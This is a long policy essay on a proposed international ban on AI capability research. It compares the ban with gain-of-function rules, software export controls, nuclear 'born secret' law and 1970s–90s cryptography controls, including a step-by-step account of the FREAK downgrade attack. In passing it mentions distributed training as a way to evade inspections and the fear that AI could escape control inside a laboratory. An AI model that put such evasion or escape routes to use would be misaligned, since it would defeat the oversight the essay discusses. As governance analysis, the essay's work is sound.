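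Defining prohibited research by technique gives clearer instructions but restricts far more than necessary. When hospitals train a model jointly, each one trains it on its own patients' records and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a coordinator, which combines them. Distributed training of a large general model can work in a similar way. The draft's exemption for specific applications describes the hospitals' work, but the draft also restricts distributed methods because they can be used to evade inspections, whether or not they make AI more capable.

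Phone chips raise a similar problem. Modern phones contain a neural processing unit, a small circuit for tasks such as recognising speech, and the draft names these units as AI chips. Read literally, the draft would restrict an engineer working to make one use less battery power. Lists also omit anything not yet invented. A list written in 2016 would probably not have included the transformer, which its inventors published the following year.

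Computation is the only basis for a line that researchers and inspectors can both measure. But about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than roughly 10^21 FLOP, so a limit set there would not have restricted them. It would not cover the theorem, and it could not sensibly be applied to chip design. It would also restrict harmless work. Training GraphCast took at least ten times the limit, so meteorologists could freely invent an optimiser but would need permission to test it on a full-sized forecast model. The rule would do more to stop people confirming ideas than having them. That may still be worthwhile, since many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

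Whether the draft covers the attention routine depends on what it counts. The routine gives the same answers as the old one but moves data around the chip more efficiently, so training finishes sooner. If it performs the same number of operations, the size of the run in FLOP does not change. But the draft refers to reducing "computational resources", which could also mean chips and hours. The danger is limited under either reading, because even a routine that kept 16 unmonitored H100s at full speed would only cut the time they need to reach 10^24 FLOP from two years to one.

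### Gain-of-function research

Biologists have worked under changing versions of such rules for over a decade. Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. One purpose is to learn which mutations would let a bird flu spread between people. A 2012 US policy covered seven types of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, the government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with a special review.

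The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued in July 2026, is much broader. It applies to any biological agent and bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and changing which species it infects. If an experiment "could potentially" have such an outcome, an independent body must review it first, within 90 days where practicable. A scientist's funding may therefore depend on whether such an outcome is a substantial risk or only a possibility.

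The old list was easy to apply but omitted some dangerous organisms. The new policy covers them, but Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that institutions with federal funding must now assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody considers risky. An effect test for AI would similarly require someone to assess thousands of ordinary machine-learning projects to find the few that matter.

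The word "achieves" makes scientists responsible for results they did not expect. A team that unexpectedly makes a virus more transmissible must stop immediately and report within 24 hours. If it fails to recognise what it has done, it can lose its grant and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The MIRI draft also provides a way to report inadvertent discoveries, but it does not promise that people who report them will go unpunished, so a researcher who stumbled on a forbidden method would have a reason to keep quiet.

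Supporters and critics disagree over whether the policy is flexible or vague. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson argues that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do, so officials should judge doubtful cases individually. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will obstruct work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

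The same article reports that funders suspended 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order that led to the policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. These suspensions are evidence that officials applying a loose definition can restrict the wrong work, though they predate the new policy. They remain in force until agencies issue detailed guidance. The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to do this, while Mondaq reports 120.

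Guidance often comes late when governments replace lists with judgements about effect. Companies that make DNA to order faced an October 2026 deadline to start screening sequences by what they do instead of by whether they resemble one on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet issued the promised guidance.

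The biology policy is less restrictive than an AI prohibition. It withholds federal money but leaves privately funded experiments legal for now. It also exempts purely computational research, unless a country, institution or person on a US list of concern is involved, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it. AI research has no equivalent boundary between computational work and the dangerous product, because the product is itself software.

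### The control on "intrusion software"

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their control list to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Scher calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

The members defined intrusion software by its function, as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's defences and then extracts data or changes how programs run. They controlled the tools for creating and operating such software and the technical knowledge for developing it. But people who defend computers need much the same knowledge. Security researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it.

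When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule in May 2015 to apply the control, researchers and technology companies protested that it would require licences for ordinary defensive work. Someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to that company. Even a conversation between colleagues in one office could have counted as an export if one of them was a foreign citizen. The department withdrew the proposal, and the United States sought to renegotiate the control with the other members.

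In 2017 the members exempted information that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States issued a rule in 2021, with a further exception for much legitimate security work. It had taken eight years to turn a definition diplomats had agreed on into one the affected specialists could accept. The exemptions added purposes to a definition based on function. That worked tolerably well because defenders and spyware sellers usually have different customers, but AI researchers who study safety and those who study capability often work for the same company on the same model.

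### The EU AI Act's research exemption

The EU takes the opposite approach and exempts almost all research. Its AI Act does not apply to systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. All six hard cases would normally be exempt while they remained research.

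The first exemption depends on purpose, which could cause disputes, for example when a university releases a research model that companies then adopt. The second depends on timing, which is easier to check. A company's duties begin when it offers a product, so it can experiment without first determining what its work might lead to.

Exempting everything before release suits a law about products, because a biased hiring program harms nobody until an employer uses it. Supporters of an AI prohibition fear that a system could escape control inside the laboratory, before anyone sells it, so the same exemption would cover the danger they want to prevent. A ban could still treat stages of research differently. It might leave theory and small experiments unrestricted, and impose duties once someone applies a new method to a large general-purpose model.

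### Fair warning of what is criminal

A treaty binds governments, which would need national laws to punish individuals. The MIRI draft calls for penalties strong enough to deter, and Scher says these could plausibly include prison. Courts are stricter about unclear wording when people can go to prison for misreading it.

In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that a criminal law is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), it reasoned that vague laws trap innocent people, let officials enforce them arbitrarily, and deter lawful speech. European human rights law similarly requires that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct is criminal.

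Critics of a research ban object that the phrase "significantly increase model capabilities" fails this test. One reply is that criminal law often uses words such as "reasonable" and "substantial", and that courts expect professionals to know their own field. This is fair for obvious cases. An engineer at a leading AI company who makes language models ten times cheaper to train could hardly claim to be surprised that the ban covers that work.

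The argument is less convincing for the weather optimiser. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that required judges to estimate the risk from an imagined typical version of a crime, but it accepted laws that apply a risk standard to what someone actually did. An effect test for research falls between the two, because the experiment is real but the court would have to decide how likely it had seemed at the time that other people would use the result dangerously.

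Advance rulings could solve much of this. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court noted that a business may be able to clarify a rule by asking the authorities, and that a law is less vague if it punishes only people who knew they were breaking it. The MIRI draft instructs the Research Controls division to answer researchers' questions. However, the draft does not set a deadline for the answers, require the division to publish them or make them binding on prosecutors. Without those guarantees, a favourable answer would offer little protection.

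The number of questions could also be a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If one in ten asked a single question a year, the division would have to answer about 28 every working day. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations and researchers register their plans in advance, with software doing much of the screening. A violation would then mean that the authorities had misclassified a plan or that someone had evaded the process. This would largely remove the risk of punishing honest mistakes, but officials would still have to make the prediction that the researchers could not, and a cautious official would have little reason to approve anything doubtful. A ruling would also cover only the submitted plan, and good research often changes direction.

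A list of approved techniques makes it clearest what the law allows, and the draft already uses one for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. But a similar list for research would forbid almost everything new, because no regulator can approve a method that nobody has invented. A list of forbidden techniques would leave researchers more freedom, but it would reveal to anyone willing to break the law which ideas the authorities considered most promising.

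A fairer law would not make criminal penalties depend on uncertain judgements about a project's likely effects. It could require people to register projects that meet measurable conditions, such as testing a new training method above a stated amount of computation. Officials would then judge the likely effects by a set deadline, and researchers could appeal. The crime would be failing to register or disobeying a written order, so researchers would know what could send them to prison. But the meteorologists would have to register their optimiser before a full-scale test, while a mathematician who proved a dangerous theorem with pen and paper would not have to register.

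## What nuclear secrecy did to open research

The United States has restricted research by subject before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about atomic weapons and nuclear power is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without government money or documents. Lawyers call this the "born secret" or "born classified" rule. Its history is the closest available test of what happens to researchers when a government controls ideas as well as materials.

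### From voluntary silence to secret laboratories

German scientists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in late 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon realised that it might make a bomb possible, and some asked whether they should stop publishing. In early 1939 Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back their results, but a French team published anyway. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) describes strong resistance to this secrecy among scientists whose work had depended for decades on free exchange. In April 1940 American physicists voluntarily agreed to withhold papers that might help Germany. In August 1942 the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the bomb, put all this work under government security.

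In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission and that well-known scientists no longer appeared in them. He concluded that the Americans were working in secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project, which had a leader by October. Soviet spies were also reporting on the Allied work, so his letter may not have been decisive. Governments would announce an AI ban, but outsiders could still draw a similar conclusion if a journal suddenly stopped printing papers on one technique.

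### How the born-secret rule works

The first draft of the 1946 Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, provided for the free circulation of basic science and allowed restrictions only on "related technical information". His committee dropped that distinction during four months of hearings, which coincided with news of Soviet espionage. It also changed the section's title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

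The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium for them, and using those materials to generate power. Information could leave the category only if the new Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. Officials therefore had to justify releasing a fact, whereas under ordinary classification they have to justify keeping it secret.

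Congress did not say whether "all data" included the ideas of people with no connection to the government. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that the phrase probably did. He suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin" to remove any doubt, but Congress never added them.

The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of wartime documents and took more than a year to release a substantial amount of information. In August 1948 it opened most research in physics and biology, if the work did not involve fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Open research on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained impossible.

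The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies see secret reactor data if they accepted the Commission's security rules, including background checks on their staff. It also widened exchanges with allies. A section of the Act, now 42 U.S.C. § 2162, requires the government to keep its remaining secrets under "continuous review". But the definition of Restricted Data hardly changed, and it still appears in Department of Energy regulations.

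### Reactors and centrifuges

University teachers and companies complained about the secrecy throughout the 1950s. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, told Congress in 1957 that colleges could teach only basic material and whatever they knew to be declassified, and that outsiders did not dare publish an original thought. An expert panel had recommended in 1956 that the born-secret rule apply only to weapons. The Commission replied that secrecy had not interfered with its duty to encourage peaceful uses. Neither side offered measurements, and both had an interest in the position they took.

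The 1946 Act also gave the government a monopoly on nuclear materials, so a company with full access to reactor designs still could not have owned the fuel. The growth of private nuclear power after 1954 therefore cannot show how much secrecy alone had held it back.

The Commission's dealings with private inventors are better documented. In 1960 several American companies wanted to develop gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate out the form needed for bombs. Officials feared that other countries could hide small centrifuge plants. But private firms in Western Europe had made much of the recent progress, and shutting out American companies would have put them at a disadvantage. So the Commission issued permits, on the condition that companies share all their technical data and license their inventions for government use. From 1961 these conditions applied even to companies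 that did not want access to government secrets.

In 1963 the Commission's staff began work on a general rule for private research. A Justice Department lawyer doubted that the Act gave the Commission such power, and a committee of the New York City Bar Association called the proposal an unconstitutional limit on free speech. The Commission revised the proposal for more than five years but never issued it, and instead negotiated contracts with individual companies. A specialised agency could not write an acceptable rule for a few firms in a narrow field, so the drafters of an AI prohibition should expect difficulty with a field as large as machine learning.

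The government continued to classify private work on separating isotopes, the different forms of an element. The head of the Department of Energy's classification office recalled at least one such case, according to a correction published by the Federation of American Scientists. It involved a technology similar to using lasers on uranium vapour. In 2001 the department classified parts of SILEX, a laser method developed by an Australian company.

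### Laser fusion

In laser fusion, lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. Scientists hope to generate electricity this way, but some of the physics is the same as in a hydrogen bomb, so restrictions meant for weapons also covered energy research.

Keith Brueckner was one of the pioneers of the idea in the 1960s, according to Scienceline. He had ties to the Commission, which sent him to a conference in Siberia in 1968. He discussed the conference, and his knowledge of how weapons use radiation to compress fuel, in an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein for the American Institute of Physics. The Commission could therefore argue that it was protecting its own secrets as well as restricting a private idea.

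In late 1969 KMS Industries, the Michigan company where Brueckner developed the idea, consulted the Atomic Energy Commission about its research. The following July, the Commission's *Classification Bulletin WNP-35* (1970) classified the use of lasers to implode materials "to high compression", and even calculations of how to do it. It gave no figure for "high", so physicists who wanted to comply had to guess what the clause covered for nearly five months, until *Classification Bulletin WNP-36* (1970) defined it in December as tenfold or greater.

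Brueckner, a private researcher, had applied for a patent on his fuel pellets two weeks before the first bulletin. That October the government put the application under a secrecy order, which delayed it for four years. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it considered the pellet an atomic weapon. In June 1980, almost ten years after Brueckner applied, a court overruled the office and held that the law allowed a patent because the pellet also had peaceful uses.

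The rules loosened in stages. In 1972 the Commission allowed physicists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, to publish the basic idea of laser compression. In December 1993, as part of a wider policy of openness, the Department of Energy released much of what remained secret about a method that heats the pellet indirectly with X-rays. The National Academies' *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) still discusses classification and the risk that fusion power could help a country improve its weapons. Private start-ups now work on fusion, and Heinrichs, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that the United States should bring their work and that of the weapons laboratories into one national strategy.

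Nobody knows whether open publication would have brought fusion power closer. According to Scienceline, thousands of scientists have worked on the problem for decades without producing a power station. Much of the subject has been open for over thirty years, so secrecy cannot be the main reason for the lack of one.

The government openly suppressed few private inventions. In 1979 the Department of Energy renewed secrecy orders on 76 privately owned patent applications, and those orders had lasted 11 years on average. These figures leave out people who avoided the field because of the rules. That may have been the larger effect, but the only evidence for it is testimony.

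### The Progressive case

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, finished an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin. It explained in general terms how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked this out from published material and his own enquiries, and the government never claimed that he had seen or stolen classified documents. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

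In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), Judge Robert Warren imposed a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. According to the encyclopedia article *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the order covered only the information in Morland's article that the Secretary of Energy designated as Restricted Data. Warren accepted that some of this was already public, but found that certain vital concepts were not. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise the relevant facts and fit them together. By that reasoning, an AI prohibition could restrict a review article that combined published methods into a better one, even if each method was legal to discuss on its own.

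Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, though the error could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

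Supporters of an AI prohibition make a similar argument about extinction. The weakness in both cases is that a large enough feared disaster can justify suppressing almost anything that might contribute to it. People who make this argument therefore need evidence that a particular publication would make the disaster appreciably more likely. Warren found that the article "could" speed up a country's work, which is weak support for so severe an order.

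The restrictions spread to the debate about the case. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to tell a senator that the supposed secret was already in print. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that the Department of Energy classified their letter, which seven newspapers then published. When the magazine asked Warren to lift his order, he replied with a classified opinion that the defendants could not read. Livermore investigated Hugh DeWitt, one of its physicists, who gave evidence in the case, for allegedly disclosing secrets in it.

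The case ended because someone else published much the same information. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, put it in a letter to members of Congress and several newspapers. On September 15 the government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley, but the next day a paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter. On September 17 the government abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed it on October 1. The Progressive ran Morland's article in November, about six months later than planned, and had to pay about $250,000 in legal costs.

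The government also confirmed Morland's account when it sued, because the Secretary of Defense swore in a public statement that the article correctly described the hydrogen bomb's basic principles. No public evidence links any country's hydrogen bomb to the article, though such a link would be hard to detect.

No higher court ever decided whether Congress can make a private person's idea secret from the moment it exists. Warren enforced the Act without discussing that question, and the government prosecuted nobody. An untested law can still deter scientists from publishing as effectively as a valid one. The Department of Energy told Congress that the law had worked, since two courts had issued orders under it. Representative Paul McCloskey called its protection "illusory". When he suggested that the threat of the law mattered more than the law itself, a department lawyer answered that this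 might well be true.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most important difference is that a nuclear weapon needs rare material. Someone who knows exactly how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes a government to produce. The House Committee on Government Operations judged that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was in effect a concession that atomic know-how was already public, and an attempt to control materials instead. Machine-learning methods are also public, in textbooks and free software, but a student can test a new one on a gaming graphics card.

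Supporters of a ban reply that the most advanced AI also depends on scarce hardware and expertise. Scher and colleagues point out that it takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can find and monitor much as they do uranium. Relatively few engineers have experience of training models on that scale. On this view, a published idea is of limited use to someone who has neither the chips nor the experience.

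The reply is a good argument for controlling chips, but it does little to justify limits on research. If scarce chips were enough to stop dangerous projects, governments could leave ideas alone, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty largely does. But better methods might eventually reduce the hardware needed for dangerous AI to something people keep at home, which no discovery in physics could have done for the material needed for a bomb. That is a stronger reason to restrict ideas than nuclear officials had, but it would also make the ideas harder to keep secret, because more people could use them.

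American physicists stopped publishing less than two years after the discovery of fission, when few people understood it. An AI prohibition would start after decades of open publication, so it could restrict only new methods. Its supporters could answer that delay is valuable even if secrecy eventually fails. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. But a lack of materials and industry also held other countries back, so it is unclear from that record how much secrecy delayed them.

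The AI prohibition in the MIRI draft would be stricter than the born-secret rule in one respect, because it forbids some research outright and nobody could get a clearance to continue it. Under the born-secret rule, scientists who passed a background check could continue nuclear research inside the government's laboratories. Department of Energy officials also told Congress in 1980 that merely possessing Restricted Data was not a crime, and that they could not force private researchers to submit it for review.

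An international ban might avoid one problem of nuclear secrecy, which restricted American scientists while foreign competitors caught up. In 1953 the Commission's director of classification said that withholding reactor data was pointless once other countries had published the same results. No foreign competitor could catch up this way under an AI ban if every country with significant AI research joined and obeyed it. But if one important country stayed out, researchers elsewhere would face the disadvantage that American companies feared with the centrifuge.

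## What cryptography controls did to open research

Cryptography is the science of keeping messages secret and checking who sent them. Until the 1970s, most of the advanced American work on it took place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. When university researchers began to publish strong methods, the government responded with secrecy orders, reviews of papers and export controls. Cryptography resembles machine learning more closely than nuclear physics does, because its methods spread as papers and software and need no rare material.

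### The letter of 1977

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA accepted that they had not used classified material but still regarded the technique as classified, according to an internal history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing work on encryption could break the rules on exporting weapons. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on encryption. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research, and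 that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own.

The letter changed how the researchers behaved anyway, although the government took no action. Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid, and they would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer now advised him that publication was legal, but that if a court disagreed, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Because the university might have found it harder to pay a student's legal costs, Hellman presented two of his students' work at the conference while they stood on stage.

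In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. They thought that reviewing papers before publication might be lawful if the review had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed. The opinion did not become public until 1980, so for almost two years researchers faced a threat that the government's own lawyers considered partly invalid.

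### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says disclosure would harm national security. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, with a threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Patent Office did not give a reason, say how long the order would last or explain how to appeal.

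*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978) includes a secrecy order, probably the one Davida received. The order required its recipients to warn anyone who had already seen the invention, unless that person was a foreigner, in which case the recipients had to say nothing to them and report the disclosure to the government. An academic who had discussed an idea at an international conference would have found this almost impossible to obey.

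The Patent Office withdrew Davida's order in June 1978. Bremer, the patent counsel who handled the application, credited the university's administration, not the formal procedure for challenging an order. Three Seattle engineers who had invented an inexpensive voice scrambler had to wait until October for their order to be withdrawn. Reason's *Data Privacy* describes press coverage and a senator's letters before the NSA decided that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". Publicity and influence helped in both cases, and an unknown inventor might not have had either. Inman told Congress in 1980 that a board of senior NSA staff now had to agree before the agency could request such an order.

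### The voluntary review of papers

Inman first sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, modelled on the born-secret rule for nuclear information. Neither Congress nor the Carter administration wanted it, so he turned to the universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, created the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel.

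The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had no security clearance. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system:

1. The NSA would consult technical societies and decide which subjects it wanted to review.
2. Authors could send the agency a manuscript at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
3. The agency would return it promptly with any proposed changes, cuts or delays, and explain them as far as it could.
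4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser three.
5. Authors and journals could ignore the result and publish.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review.

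By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the review procedure as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to academic research. But Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart after about a decade as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Both accounts could be right if the procedure still existed but few authors used it.

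This record is weak evidence that a similar system would work for machine learning. As Wallerstein noted, cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency was expert in the subject. Tens of thousands of people attend AI conferences. The NSA also worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might get through review. That risk would be greater for an AI prohibition, because its research limits are largely meant to stop rare breakthroughs.

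The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university research, and approved one from Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rivest used the money to develop RSA, which became one of the most widely used encryption methods. According to the NSA's internal history, his proposal was too general for the agency to spot the threat. Expert codebreakers could not predict the effect of a project in their own field, so officials judging machine-learning proposals would probably make similar mistakes.

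In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors, and suggested they seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded both, but required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing them. MIT objected to that wording, and Rivest's grant did not arrive until September 1981, more than a year after the NSA objected.

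### Encryption software as a munition

Until late 1996 the United States treated most strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The National Research Council gives a key length of 40 bits as the usual dividing line between weak and strong encryption. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities as a 40-bit one.

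American companies could sell stronger products at home, but many sold weakened versions abroad. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took about eight days to break a connection protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes pressure from Microsoft and other companies for permission to sell their best security products abroad, while the NSA and the FBI publicly defended limits on the strength of exported encryption.

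The NSA also weakened encryption used within the United States. In the 1970s it pressed IBM to shorten the key of the Data Encryption Standard, an encryption method for banks and other businesses. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, declassified documents show that the agency wanted a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. The National Research Council points out that some of the agency's other changes strengthened the method against an attack that was not widely known at the time.

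In December 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules. Encryption was no longer legally a munition, but exporters still needed licences. According to Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, anyone could export a book containing encryption code, but exporting the same code on a disk required a licence. Posting the code online counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. The department exempted other software that came from basic research or was already public, but not encryption software.

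The court record also contains evidence of the harm the controls did. Peter Junger, a law professor, withheld some of his work because he feared breaking the rules. The government found that another person had broken them by posting a program online. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, faced a criminal investigation, which prosecutors closed in 1996 without charging him. Companies said they had good reason not to criticise the system in public, because they depended on the regulators for licences. These accounts show that the controls deterred some people, but not how much research or software was lost.

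### Whether source code is speech

Three people went to court over the cryptography controls in the 1990s. Their cases were mainly about source code, the form of a program that people write and read before a computer translates it into machine instructions.

Phil Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a disk of code from a published cryptography textbook. The State Department allowed the book but classified the disk as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, thought it absurd that the government controlled encryption but not *hash functions*, which turn data into a short, fixed-length value. He designed an encryption method called Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system. His code filled fewer than four pages and could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function. The State Department nevertheless told him he needed a licence to export the code, a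 description in English and even his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper after he sued. Junger wanted to publish encryption programs as part of his work on computers and the law.

| Case | Main ruling on free speech | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* | A trial court in 1996 assumed that code was speech but upheld the controls | An appeals court returned the case in 1997 without deciding the speech question |
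| *Bernstein* | An appeals panel in 1999 held the licensing of encryption source code unconstitutional | The appeals court withdrew the opinion, and a trial court dismissed the case in 2003 |
| *Junger* | An appeals court in 2000 held that the First Amendment protects source code | The court returned the case for review under new rules and did not decide whether the controls were valid |

In *Bernstein*, the government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Judge Betty Fletcher replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. In her view, code did not lose First Amendment protection just because it could also control a machine.

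She then treated the licensing system as a prior restraint, like the order against The Progressive. A system that requires permission to speak must set a short time limit for decisions and allow prompt review by a court. The censor, not the speaker, must also go to court and prove that the restriction is justified. Officials had 90 days to decide on an encryption licence, but no limit applied if they referred the application to the president. A rejected applicant could not ask a court to review the decision.

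Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought the government was regulating a tool, because most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it. He would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful when officials applied them to his academic work.

Even the majority opinion was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is not expressive, and she left open whether a licensing system with better safeguards would be lawful. The opinion also has no binding force, because the court withdrew it less than five months later, after its judges voted to rehear the case (Hug 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government then relaxed the rules, and the trial court eventually dismissed the case after the government said it did not intend to enforce them against Bernstein's work.

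*Junger* is therefore the strongest surviving ruling from the three cases. It binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it lets judges consider what a program does when they decide whether the government may restrict it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the encryption controls. A government that restricted machine-learning code would probably have to justify the restriction in court, but it would not automatically lose.

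### How weak encryption survived for two decades

By the late 1990s even the NSA supported looser export controls, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015). In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review. Authors could post public source code if they notified the government, and in 2021 the department dropped that requirement for most such code.

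The weakened methods remained in widely used software. In 2015 researchers announced two attacks that exploited them, called FREAK and Logjam. FREAK worked like this:

1. In the 1990s, export rules limited foreign versions of web browsers to 512-bit RSA keys. (RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary encryption keys to give the same protection.)
2. Websites needed to communicate with both foreign and American browsers. The standard for secure web connections therefore let the browser and the website's server choose a strong or an "export" method each time they connected.
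3. After the government relaxed the rules, many operators left the export option switched on so that old browsers would still work.
4. An attacker on the same network, for example in a café, could intercept a modern browser's opening message and change it to request export encryption.
5. The server replied with a 512-bit key. Because of a programming error, several major browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong one.
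6. By 2015 an attacker could break that key within hours for about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same key repeatedly, so the attacker could then read or alter later connections too.

When researchers announced FREAK in March 2015, scans found that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak keys. Users were at risk only if their browser also had the error, which software companies soon corrected.

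Logjam attacked connections that used Diffie-Hellman key exchange. It exploited a flaw in the standard itself, so it also worked against browsers without the FREAK error. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

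Programmers and website operators share the blame, since they could have removed the weak encryption option years earlier, but it existed only because the government had required it. An AI prohibition that required chips to contain locks on their speed or connections could leave a similar problem behind. Manufacturers might keep the locks in later designs after the rules changed, and an attacker who learned to trigger one could disable a hospital's or a bank's computers.

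### Whether the controls failed

Open research in cryptography survived, and the government gave up most of its controls within 25 years. Critics of research limits can reasonably treat this history as a warning. The methods spread too quickly to contain. When a magazine described RSA in August 1977, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report.

However, the controls were mild. No general law forbade private research, authors could ignore the NSA's reviews, and Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home. The controls cost software companies sales and left online businesses with weaker protection, so the pressure to relax them was strong. Their collapse is weak evidence of what would happen to a strict ban that most governments and voters supported. But an AI prohibition would restrict a far more valuable industry, possibly for decades, and its supporters should expect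 at least as much commercial pressure.

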